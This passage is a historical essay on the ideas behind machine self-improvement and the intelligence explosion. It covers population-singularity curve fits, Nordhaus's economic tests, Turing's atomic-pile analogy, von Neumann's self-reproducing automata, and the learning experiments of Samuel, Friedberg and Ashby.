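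The two-thousand-year pattern may never have existed in the form they supposed. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/*N*, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the formula makes the population infinite. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE and somewhat faster than that until about 1700. The steep straight line begins only around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. That line reaches zero in 2030, but the data deviate from it after 2000. The 1960 formula also fits the distant past poorly. It gives about 95 million people for the year 1, less than a third of a later estimate of 300 million.

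Yakovenko replaces the blow-up with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This extrapolation also seems to be failing, since United Nations figures passed that number in 2025 and the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. He used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but that does not explain the half-century gap between the two peak dates.

The population forecast is therefore a warning to anyone who extrapolates another accelerating trend. It failed despite a close fit and a plausible mechanism, and total population was a poor warning sign because it stayed on the curve for 30 years after the growth rate had turned. Even so, Ediev thinks the good fit may reflect a real feedback in which more people produced more knowledge and better survival. Other accelerating trends need not slow for the same reason. Limits on how many children people can have, or want, do not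 apply to inventions or computers, though these may have limits of their own. Feedback from machines that design machines is a separate case. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective in *Science* the same article quotes, applies the warning to technology and AI, where present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

### Tests on the economy

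Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted both population and economic output to curves that become infinite at the same date, 2052 plus or minus 10 years. They interpreted the date as a transition to some new kind of behaviour. Using his way of rounding off the curve, Yakovenko found that a date as late as 2040 or 2050 could not be reconciled with population figures after 2000.

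Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, modeled how computing could make growth accelerate, then looked for the signs that, according to the model, should precede the acceleration. He used "Singularity" to mean a boundary after which economic growth rises sharply, a narrower idea than a break in human affairs.

The model's results depend on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that its share of their total spending rises. Eventually, a fixed number of workers no longer limits output. If it is below 1, computing's share falls as it gets cheaper, and labour continues to limit output. *Failed Singularity Model*, a commentary on the paper, describes a typical simulation with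 an elasticity of 1.25, a constant supply of labour and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Capital's share of income rises slowly and economic growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this and compared them with the data. Two of them were that the capital share would rise toward 100 per cent and that productivity growth would speed up. Productivity growth was slowing down. For four of the six predictions, the best estimates had the opposite sign from the one the model requires. He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the tests, gives his conclusion as not before 2100.

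These are better tests than a fitted curve, because several of them could have come out either way and the productivity test looks at a growth rate, which is where the break in the population trend first appeared. Their weakness is that Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before large language models came into wide use. The model also has a long early phase in which the capital share is small and growth looks normal, so the absence of strong signs in the data of that time is modest evidence about later decades. Extending the results to 2100 requires assuming that the slow trends of the early 21st century will last another 80 years.

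## Critical size: Turing's atomic pile and von Neumann's complexity threshold

Claim (b) is about machines that build better machines. This process could keep growing, or it could die out as each step achieves less than the one before. The outcome depends on a threshold, like the critical size in a nuclear chain reaction. Turing applied the idea of a threshold to ideas in a mind, and von Neumann applied it to machines that build machines.

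Turing makes the comparison in the last part of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), where he gives what evidence he has that a machine could pass for a person in conversation. He starts from Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds to some extent and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compares the machine to an atomic pile, the term then used for a nuclear reactor, and the idea to a neutron entering the pile from outside. The neutron causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below the critical size, but in a large enough pile the disturbance will "very likely" go on increasing until it destroys the pile.

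Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and may turn one idea into a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but did not answer. If some people are already supercritical, a supercritical machine would only have to match an inventive person.

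Turing then compared the mind to an onion. One explains some of its operations mechanically and strips them off like a skin, then does the same with what remains, and may finally find nothing inside. He wrote that neither passage claimed to be a convincing argument, and called them "recitations tending to produce belief". He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the conversation test. The pile is therefore weak evidence by Turing's own account, but it is a good model for calculations, although he did not use it for any.

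### The arithmetic of a chain of ideas

Reactor physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor *k*. *Neutron multiplication factor*, a chapter of a university textbook, defines *k* as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. A reaction is subcritical when *k* is below 1 and supercritical when it is above 1. For a mind, *k* would be the average number of further ideas that each idea leads to.

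One idea then leads on average to *k* ideas in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total, counting the original idea, is

*T* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

The terms after the 1 add up to *k* times the whole series, so *T* = 1 + *kT*. If *k* is below 1, this gives *T* = 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 for *k* = 0.5, 10 for *k* = 0.9 and 100 for *k* = 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

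| *k* | Expected total after 10 generations | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | 2.1 million |

The threshold is sharp in the long run but hard to detect at first. After ten generations, a mind with *k* = 0.99 would have produced about 10 ideas, and one with *k* = 1.01 about 12.

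A subcritical mind can also be very productive if other people keep feeding it ideas. Reactor operators know this effect well, because a shut-down reactor usually still contains a source of neutrons. In an example from a US Department of Energy training handbook, *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a source supplies 100 neutrons per generation and *k* is 0.6. The number of neutrons rises from 100 to 160, then to 196, and levels off at 250. On the next page, *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), the source supplies 1,000 neutrons a second, and the level is 2,500 a second at *k* = 0.6 and about 71,400 at *k* = 0.986. A large output therefore doesn't prove that a mind or a machine is supercritical, and the way to test this is to see what happens when the outside supply stops.

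Turing was right to write "very likely", since *k* is only an average and a supercritical chain can still die out by chance. Suppose that each idea leads to two more with probability 0.6 and to none with probability 0.4, so that *k* is 1.2. Let *q* be the probability that a chain starting from one idea eventually dies out. This happens if the first idea leads nowhere, or if it leads to two ideas and both of their chains die out:

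*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is the probability that a chain dies out, even though the expected total is infinite. If ten separate ideas each start a chain, the probability that all ten die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. A supercritical pile gets so many stray neutrons that one of them soon starts a chain that lasts.

The model measures the number of ideas but not their quality, so a crank who turns every remark he hears into an endless theory is supercritical, even though a careful scientist who has one good idea a year may not be. *k* is also fixed, so growth is only exponential if the generations are equally long. Faster growth would require some ideas to raise *k* by improving the mind that has them. Nothing like this happens in an atomic pile, because neutrons do not enlarge the pile they travel through. Someone outside has to add uranium,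 and Turing did not say what the equivalent would be for a mind.

### Why a machine seems bound to build a simpler one

Von Neumann's complexity threshold applies to the automaton that does the building. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture to brain scientists at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, he asked whether an automaton could build another as complicated as itself. He used "automaton" to include both computers and living organisms.

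Organisms regularly produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Yet there is a plausible argument that a machine could only build machines simpler than itself. If machine A can build machine B, then A must in some way contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment that reads the description and does the building. A should therefore be more complicated than B. This is consistent with experience in factories, where a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes.

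Von Neumann returned to the problem in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death as the first part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He remarked that each of the two opposite conclusions seems obvious once one is in the right frame of mind. He used "complication" to mean the difficulty of what an object can do, not how intricate it looks. He had no way of measuring this, so he used the number of parts, the crudest possible standard.

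To make the question exact, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating in a container with an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. He had described eight kinds to a group of friends in June 1948. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a part that welds, a part that cuts and a muscle that contracts to zero length when stimulated. The automaton tests each part that bumps into it to identify it, and joins the ones it needs. The choice of parts is a matter of common sense, but von Neumann warned that a bad choice would ruin the inquiry. Parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, while starting from single atoms would mean getting stuck on questions of chemistry.

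### Constructor, copier, controller and description

The solution came from Turing's universal machine, which can imitate a machine twice its own size because the extra complexity is in the instructions on its tape. Turing's machine only prints marks. Von Neumann replaced it with a machine that makes other machines, and divided the work among three components:

- **The constructor (A)** takes a description of any automaton and builds that automaton from the loose parts.
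- **The copier (B)** takes a description and makes a duplicate of it, as an office machine duplicates a punched tape.
- **The controller (C)** starts the constructor, then the copier, puts the duplicate description into the new automaton and cuts it loose.

The description is a chain of parts that the machine carries inside it. Suppose a machine consists of a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a controller (C), and somebody inserts a description of all three. The constructor builds a second machine from the description. The copier duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the second machine and releases it. The new machine is identical to the first, including the description, so it can repeat the process.

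Von Neumann's design avoids an infinite regress because the description that the machine carries covers only A, B and C. A complete description of the machine would have to include the description it carries, which would have to include a description of itself, and so on for ever. The machine uses the description once as instructions and once as an object to copy without interpretation, and the copying supplies what the instructions leave out. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. Living cells treat DNA in much the same way, using it to make proteins and copying it when they divide, but nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953.

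Complication can also increase in this scheme. If a machine consisting only of A, B and C is given a description of A, B, C and a further device F, it builds a successor that also contains F, as do all later generations. The successor has more working parts than its parent, which the argument from machine tools had seemed to rule out. However, the extra complexity came from whoever included the plan of F in the description, not from the parent.

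Chance can supply it as well. Von Neumann considered what happens if one element of the system changes at random:

- **A change in the working A, B or C** usually stops the machine from reproducing itself completely.
- **A change in the description of A, B or C** makes the next generation sterile.
- **A change in the description of F** gives the next generation an altered device, F′, and leaves its ability to reproduce intact, so its own successors inherit F′.

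Von Neumann thought the definition of self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations, since otherwise a growing crystal would count. Under his scheme, a change to the working F alone would not be inherited, because the constructor builds from the description without examining F.

### The "explosive" passage

In his fifth Illinois lecture, von Neumann described this threshold in language close to that used for bombs. He said there is a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", but above which synthesis, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". Each automaton could then produce others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

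It is uncertain how much of the wording is von Neumann's. The recording no longer exists, and the typescript made from it had gaps and unintelligible passages. The editor, Arthur Burks, bracketed writing that was strictly his own. The "explosive" passage is not in brackets, but Burks warned that he had also heavily edited much of the unbracketed text.

The phrase "critical size" has independent support from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote about this work in the same 1958 memorial issue as Ulam's tribute. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, reported that automata below a critical size can build only automata smaller than themselves, while some at or above it can reproduce or even evolve. He did not use the word "explosive". The Hixon lecture, which von Neumann published himself in 1951, uses neither term, but it describes a minimum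 level above which complication can become "self-supporting and even increasing". The idea is therefore certainly von Neumann's, but the word "explosive" appears only in the Illinois text, which was not published until a year after Good's paper on the intelligence explosion.

The analogy with uranium has limits because, on von Neumann's account, size is necessary but not sufficient. A lump of uranium above its critical size needs only a stray neutron to set it off, but a heap of ten million girders and muscles will never do anything, which is why he included the condition "if properly arranged". The critical size also depends, as he said, on how one defines the parts. For example, it is one if a whole bacterium counts as a part.

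A further weakness is that von Neumann argued for only half of the threshold in any detail. He showed how a large enough automaton could reproduce, but not that every smaller one must fail. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he said he would prove only that certain automata exist, and that he could not show that his designs were the best possible or his assumptions the weakest. He also asked in the manuscript whether automata can evolve from less efficient types to more efficient ones, but he could not answer fully because nobody had defined "efficiency". Shannon attached the same proviso to his remark about evolution.

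The manuscript replaced the floating parts with a grid, a simplification Ulam had suggested. Each square of an endless plane is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states that can cause a copy of itself to form elsewhere on the plane. Von Neumann stopped work in about 1953, and Burks later completed the design. According to *From Idea to Reality*, one machine with its description would take up about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. A physical machine would also need fuel, energy and a means of repairing damage, which the design leaves out.

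### McCulloch's learning machines

McCulloch had been in the audience at the Hixon Symposium, and in September 1952 he added learning to von Neumann's scheme in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (McCulloch, 1952). His main interest in the paper was machines that would work out the rules of chess by playing opponents who refuse to go on after an illegal move. Near the end he summarised von Neumann's self-copying machine. Since such a machine is "inherently capable of learning", he wrote, it could make other machines "better adapted to its environment", or machines that changed as the environment changed. He presumably meant better adapted than the machine that built them.

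McCulloch applied this idea to the past, although it sounds like a forecast of an intelligence explosion. He suggested that we could see human beings as the product of a long line of robots, each made by a simpler one, going back to the primordial slime. He did not discuss what the machines might go on to build, or how quickly.

McCulloch's step from learning to better offspring also needs something that von Neumann's design does not provide. A machine that learns to play chess has changed its own working state, but its successors are built from the description, so they start without what it learned. To pass the lesson on, the machine would have to write it into the description, and if the lesson called for different equipment, it would have to work out which change to the description would produce that equipment. McCulloch did not say how it would do this. He argued in general terms that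 the machine could learn, because a Turing machine can respond to marks that the outside world makes on its tape, which he took to be enough for learning from experience. This makes learning possible in principle but does not show how to program it.

### Copying, complexity and intelligence

An organism or machine can become better adapted without becoming more intelligent, or even more complex. A tapeworm, for example, is so well adapted to living in other animals' intestines that it has no gut of its own. Von Neumann had made a similar point at Illinois, where he said that calling an automaton good or bad is meaningless without naming the surroundings it has to work in. McCulloch's remark is therefore compatible with machines copying themselves without becoming more complex, or becoming more complex without becoming more intelligent.

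The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli found that copying can easily go on without any growth in complexity. *From Idea to Reality* describes his experiments, which he began by hand on graph paper and continued from 1953 on the computer of von Neumann's group at Princeton. In the simplest version, each number in a row of squares copied itself as many squares away as its own value, so a 3 put another 3 three squares along. When two numbers were due to land in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. These rules produced reproduction and inherited variation, but the population could settle into a stable state, and Barricelli concluded that the numbers would never become more than numbers.

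He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. In 1959 and 1960 he made rival groups play a simple game, Tac Tix, for squares that both tried to enter. In several runs they got better at the game, but the results varied, and in at least one case a parasite disrupted its host's progress. The experiments were small, but they are evidence against the assumption that machines which copy themselves with variations will automatically become more complex or capable.

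Von Neumann's design shows that a machine can copy itself even if its parts cannot copy themselves. It also shows that a machine can build one more complex than itself, if complexity means the number of working parts. It does not show that intelligence can grow this way, because the device F can be anything. The constructor would build a better computer or a pile of useless girders equally well.

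Claim (b) requires a machine that can design, but von Neumann's machine only builds from plans supplied by a person or by random mutation. Its own abilities have no effect on how good those plans are. The machine Good had in mind would have to write the description of its successor, and write a better one than its own makers had written. Von Neumann did remove one general objection to this, that a machine can only produce something simpler than itself. If sound, that objection would have ruled out claim (b).

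A process can also meet von Neumann's conditions for being "explosive" and still be extremely slow, because his result does not specify a rate. If every machine makes one copy per cycle and the parts never run out, the number of machines grows exponentially, doubling each cycle. But von Neumann did not estimate how long a cycle would take, how often mutations would occur or how many of them would be improvements. He expected most random mutations to be lethal. His own examples of automata above the critical size were living organisms, which have been evolving for more than three billion years and for most of that time were no more complex than single cells.

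Turing expected deliberate design to be much faster than natural selection. In his plan for educating a machine like a child, an experimenter tries one version after another. This process resembles natural selection, but the experimenter does not have to wait for lucky mutations. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it. The experimenter is human, so the extra speed comes from human intelligence and would not increase as the machine improved unless the machine took over some of the experimenter's work.

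## Self-improving machines and whether they can surpass their makers

A machine could take over much or little of the experimenter's work, and the writers of the 1950s used "learning" and "self-improvement" for very different amounts of it. Three kinds need separate names:

- **Tuning:** the machine adjusts numbers, or picks from a list of options, inside a program that otherwise stays as its author wrote it.
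- **Rewriting:** the machine changes the instructions of its own program, so it can end up with a method that nobody put on a list.
- **Successor design:** the machine works out the plan of another machine or program, which need not resemble it.

Claim (b) is about machines that design their successors. A machine could keep getting better at checkers for years and still be useless at designing machines. Rewriting its own program would also be enough, if the machine could change every part of it, including the part that makes the changes. Tuning and rewriting are hard to separate because a stored-program computer keeps its instructions as numbers. In practice, the distinction depends on how much the programmer has fixed in advance.

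Turing expected some readers to find any learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that those rules do stay the same, and that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws are passed and repealed under it.

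### Proposals from Turing, Dartmouth and Good

In 1950, Turing discussed self-improvement in his reply to the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine solving *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0 has the equation as its subject matter, and that in this sense a machine can also be its own subject matter. It may help to write its own programs, or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It can also observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He considered these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

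A machine that modifies its own programs is rewriting them, or tuning them if the changes are small. Predicting the effect of a change to its own structure is closer to designing a successor, since a designer has to know what a change will do before anyone builds it. But Turing did not say that the machine would think of the changes itself, and someone else supplies the purpose.

Self-improvement next appears as a research topic in the proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote in August 1955. The proposal introduced the name "artificial intelligence" and listed self-improvement fifth among its seven topics. The three-sentence entry suggests that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserve further study, and that one could probably also study the question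 in the abstract. It does not describe the schemes, distinguish tuning from more ambitious kinds of self-improvement, or claim that the process would lead to runaway growth in intelligence.

Good defined learning more exactly in his lecture. Any organisation with an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which he called a procedure of type II, and improving that method is learning of type II. Higher types follow in the same way. For example, a chess player who studies her lost games learns in the ordinary sense. If she notices that studying endings helps her more than studying openings, and changes her timetable, her learning is of type II.

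Type II learning can occur with any of the three kinds of self-improvement. A program that only tunes itself, by adjusting a single number that controls how fast it learns, is still learning at type II. Good's definition is the closest thing in the 1950s to the later idea of recursive self-improvement. But it requires only "some tendency to improve", so the gains could shrink at every level. Good applied the definition to the brain when he introduced it, and conjectured that successive layers of the cortex correspond to higher and higher types of learning.

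He also thought that an automaton could improve without responding to the outside world, by rewarding itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences. To do this, it needs a measure of "better". If the experiences are points that fall into clusters, a formula can measure how well a classification separates them. In more general cases, the machine would need to measure how simple a description is. Good thought that even a poor measure would be enough, and that without an explicit one the machine would have to rely on something like our aesthetic pleasure in a simple hypothesis.

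### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's experiments at IBM are the best evidence from the decade that a machine can improve through experience. He had a checkers program running in 1952 and a learning version in 1955, which he demonstrated on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes the design and the results.

A computer cannot play checkers by examining every possibility. Samuel estimated that this would involve 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and gave each resulting position a score. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply with the worst score for the program, and picked its own move accordingly. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position:

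score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* measures how the two sides compare on one feature, such as freedom of movement, and each *w* is the weight of that feature.

Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time, kept the rest in reserve, and adjusted the weights of those in use as it played. At each move, it compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. Looking ahead gives a more reliable estimate, so the program treated the difference as an error in the earlier score. Suppose mobility had a value of 2 and a weight of 4, and control of the centre had a value of −3 and a weight of 1. The score was then 8 − 3 = 5. If looking ahead gave 9, the earlier score was too low, so mobility should have had more weight and control of the centre less. The program kept a running record of this evidence for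 each feature and set the weights from it. A feature that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it.

In self-play, the program acted as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept the same ones. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring system for the next game. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This large change was meant to move Alpha away from a scoring system that no small change could improve.

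The first test was a series of 28 games.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play, according to Samuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | steadily improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha's results against Beta do not measure how much Samuel's checkers program improved, because Beta adopted any version of Alpha that beat it. Alpha lost most often in the last seven games, when the play was at its best. The evidence of the program's quality is therefore the opinion of the people who played against it, some of them fairly good amateurs. Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. After 28 games, however, the program still could not win an ending with two kings against one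 king in a double corner, a gap that a beginner would notice. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes its successor as greatly improved but "still unable to outplay checker masters".

This is tuning. Samuel also wanted the program to invent new features, but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. Nor did the program do type II learning, which Samuel did himself. After the first series he decided that the program learned too erratically, and changed the learning procedure. For example, he had it bring in a new feature every 32 moves instead of every eight, and made it learn less from its opponent's blunders. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, drew six and lost four, compared with 12 losses in the first series. Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting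 Alpha's scoring for some of the games.

Samuel also fixed the program's goal by preventing it from altering the scoring term for having more pieces than the opponent. If he had reversed that term's sign, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose. The program learned by adjusting its scoring to match what it found by looking ahead. Without the fixed term, it could have achieved a perfect match by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

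### Friedberg's program-altering machine

Richard Friedberg, a second-year medical student at Harvard, tried having a computer rewrite a program. He ran his tests at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie in the summer of 1957. He told The Harvard Crimson, in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to…* (1958), that before a machine could translate languages or practise a profession, people would have to either reduce the activity to an exact science or build a machine that could do things "without being told precisely how".

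An IBM 704 simulated a tiny imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" that judged its results and a "learner" that altered its program. The program had 64 instructions, at first chosen at random. A typical task was to find the AND of two binary digits (1 if both digits are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in a given place. According to Friedberg's first report (1958), the learner tried many programs and scored the instructions that might occupy each location. It favoured the ones most often present when the program succeeded. Successful instructions should then have accumulated until the whole program worked.

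The machine solved some very simple problems, but Minsky reported in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about 1,000 times longer than expected from pure chance. Repeatedly testing new sets of 64 random instructions would have been far faster than the machine's learning method.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in the second part of *A Learning Machine*, modified the procedure and gave the machine some useful instructions to start with, after which it did only a little worse than chance. They also ran machines without the scoring mechanism. These generally did worse, and they concluded that scoring could be the basis of a learning machine. Minsky disagreed. He thought each modification had merely made the machine take larger random steps, bringing its behaviour closer to blind search, and he wanted to see a result better than chance before crediting the learning.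 Friedberg and his colleagues had real success when they divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve them one after another, but this version did not use scoring.

Minsky gave two reasons for the failure. First, a small change to a program usually has either no effect on its success or a very large one, so a machine that changes one instruction at a time gets no sign of whether it is nearing a solution. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American West. Second, it is difficult to assign credit. An instruction that puts a digit in position 5 is valuable only if a later instruction reads that position. Credit for a working program therefore belongs to groups of instructions, but Friedberg's procedure gave it to each instruction separately.

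Samuel's program had a much easier task than Friedberg's machine in two ways. Small changes to its weights had small effects, and it could learn before a game ended. His games averaged 68 moves, of which about 20 changed the scoring, while Friedberg's machine received one success-or-failure signal for each complete run of its program. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the total number of them. He wrote that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would "feel very sore indeed" by the end.

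So tuning worked in the 1950s, while rewriting did worse than luck. Neither experiment tested successor design.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

An old argument suggests that a machine could never surpass its maker. Ada Lovelace wrote in an 1842 memoir on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he planned but never completed, that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People often add "only" before "do" when they repeat this, but Turing remarked in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word.

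Turing first repeated the physicist Douglas Hartree's point that Lovelace had described the machines of her day and had not ruled out a machine that learns. He then argued that the Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine could learn, the Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed. The Engine may therefore have had the ability all along without Lovelace having any evidence of it. This argument depends on some digital machine being able to learn, and Samuel's program did so a few years later.

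Turing answered the claim that a machine can never do anything new by saying that nobody can be sure his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. He answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him very often. He admitted that this was mostly because he had calculated carelessly, and that a critic would give him the credit for the surprise. But he thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone. For example, a person can know every rule of checkers without knowing the best move.

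Elsewhere in the paper he gave the example of a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used 1,000 units of storage and answered any 16-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its answers to predict its reply to a new number. He likewise expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

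These replies show that people can write programs whose behaviour they cannot foresee, but that is not enough to establish claim (b), since a table of random numbers is also unpredictable. The machine has to be better than its maker at something, and Samuel's result is a stronger answer here than any of Turing's. Samuel did not know the right weights, so he could not order the program to use them, only to look for them. Lovelace's sentence applies to the learning procedure, which he wrote line by line, but not to the play it produced.

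### Ashby: selection from random variation

By 1950, the idea that a chess program might beat its author was already familiar. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) mentions the possibility and adds that a designer who was annoyed enough could weaken the machine's play. A machine might win merely because it calculates faster or makes fewer mistakes.

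Ashby (1952) argued in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* that a machine can come to contain more design than its designer put into it. Many people had thought this self-evidently impossible, and had used that as a premise in an argument for the existence of God, since the design found in living things would then need a source with at least as much design. Ashby's designer can let the machine vary its play at random and keep the variations that do well. The outcomes of the games give the machine information that the designer never had, so in time it can show more design than the designer gave it. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment.

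Ashby kept the part of the old principle that says extra design has to come from somewhere, but held that it need not come from the maker. His account fits Darwinian evolution and a machine that plays against strong opponents. It fits Samuel's self-play less well, since Alpha and Beta had no outside opponent to learn from and their environment was little more than the rules of checkers. Turing's point about consequences fits that case better, because the improvement came from working out what followed from those rules.

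*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) extended the argument from chess to intelligence in general. Ashby noted that intelligence tests had found almost nobody with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so waiting for a genius to solve the problems of modern society would not help much. He compared this to the Romans trying to breed stronger slaves. The steam engine increased human strength instead, by letting a man with a shovel drive a whole factory. A workman who controls a thousand horsepower has 10,000 times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby calculated that amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million.

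He argued that intelligence is a power of selection. Producing ideas is easy, because any random process produces all of them eventually. A true equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a set of 50, can be encoded as a string of about 73 binary digits. If a left turn after a collision counts as 0 and a right turn as 1, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that string more than 100,000 times a second. A mathematician differs from a doodling child in rejecting the false equations.

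Ashby measured selection in bits, the number of times one would have to halve the alternatives to get down to one. In his example, someone who knows only two plumbers decides to call one of them, which is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby concluded that a designer can likewise make a small selection by choosing a machine, and the machine can then make a much larger one.

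Ashby had built a simple example, the Homeostat, from four connected boxes with a needle on each. When the needles drifted from the centre, the machine changed its internal settings, drawing on about 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers, until one held the needles steady. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would work.

### The cost of the search

Ashby's argument shows that a machine can select more than its designer did, but not that it can do so in a reasonable time. In his own example, the secretary finds the number quickly because the directory is in alphabetical order. She can open it in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain Green, and repeat this at most 16 times. If the entries were in random order, she would have to read about 25,000 of them on average. The selection is 15.6 bits in both cases, but in the first case somebody had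 already done most of the work by sorting the names.

The same is true of the equations. There are about 10²² strings of 13 symbols, so a child who doodled one string a second would need around 400 trillion years to produce them all. The air is faster, but somebody would have to check every string it produced. A test that rejects 49,999 of every 50,000 candidates yields only about 0.0003 bits of information per trial on average, whereas a test that divides the possibilities in half yields a full bit. Ashby wrote that selection is most efficient when "accept" and "reject" are equally likely.

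He devoted the second half of the paper to this difficulty. He imagined a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can take 100 values. A machine that tests every combination must make 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, tests. At one test a second, the search would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine that made a million tests every microsecond would still need 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the machine can find the right value of each component separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second.

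Shortening the search in this way therefore depends on whether the components are independent. Ashby thought that social and economic problems would often break up into nearly separate parts, at least for a time, but conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately. He also listed other ways to shorten a search: experimenting on a model instead of the real thing, using knowledge from similar problems, and exploiting the fact that small changes often have small effects. Chess lacks this last property, since moving a rook by one square can turn a won game into a lost one, so he thought it was a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

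Friedberg's experiment can serve as a test of Ashby's hope, although neither man presented it that way. The learner used Ashby's fast method, treating the 64 instructions as separate components and looking for the best value of each. It did worse than blind search because a program's instructions depend on one another. Friedberg's success with divided problems supports the other half of Ashby's argument. If random trial takes 100,000 attempts to solve one task, it takes about 10 billion to solve two unrelated tasks at the same time, but only 200,000 to solve them one after the other. However, the learner could not divide the problems itself, so people had to do it.

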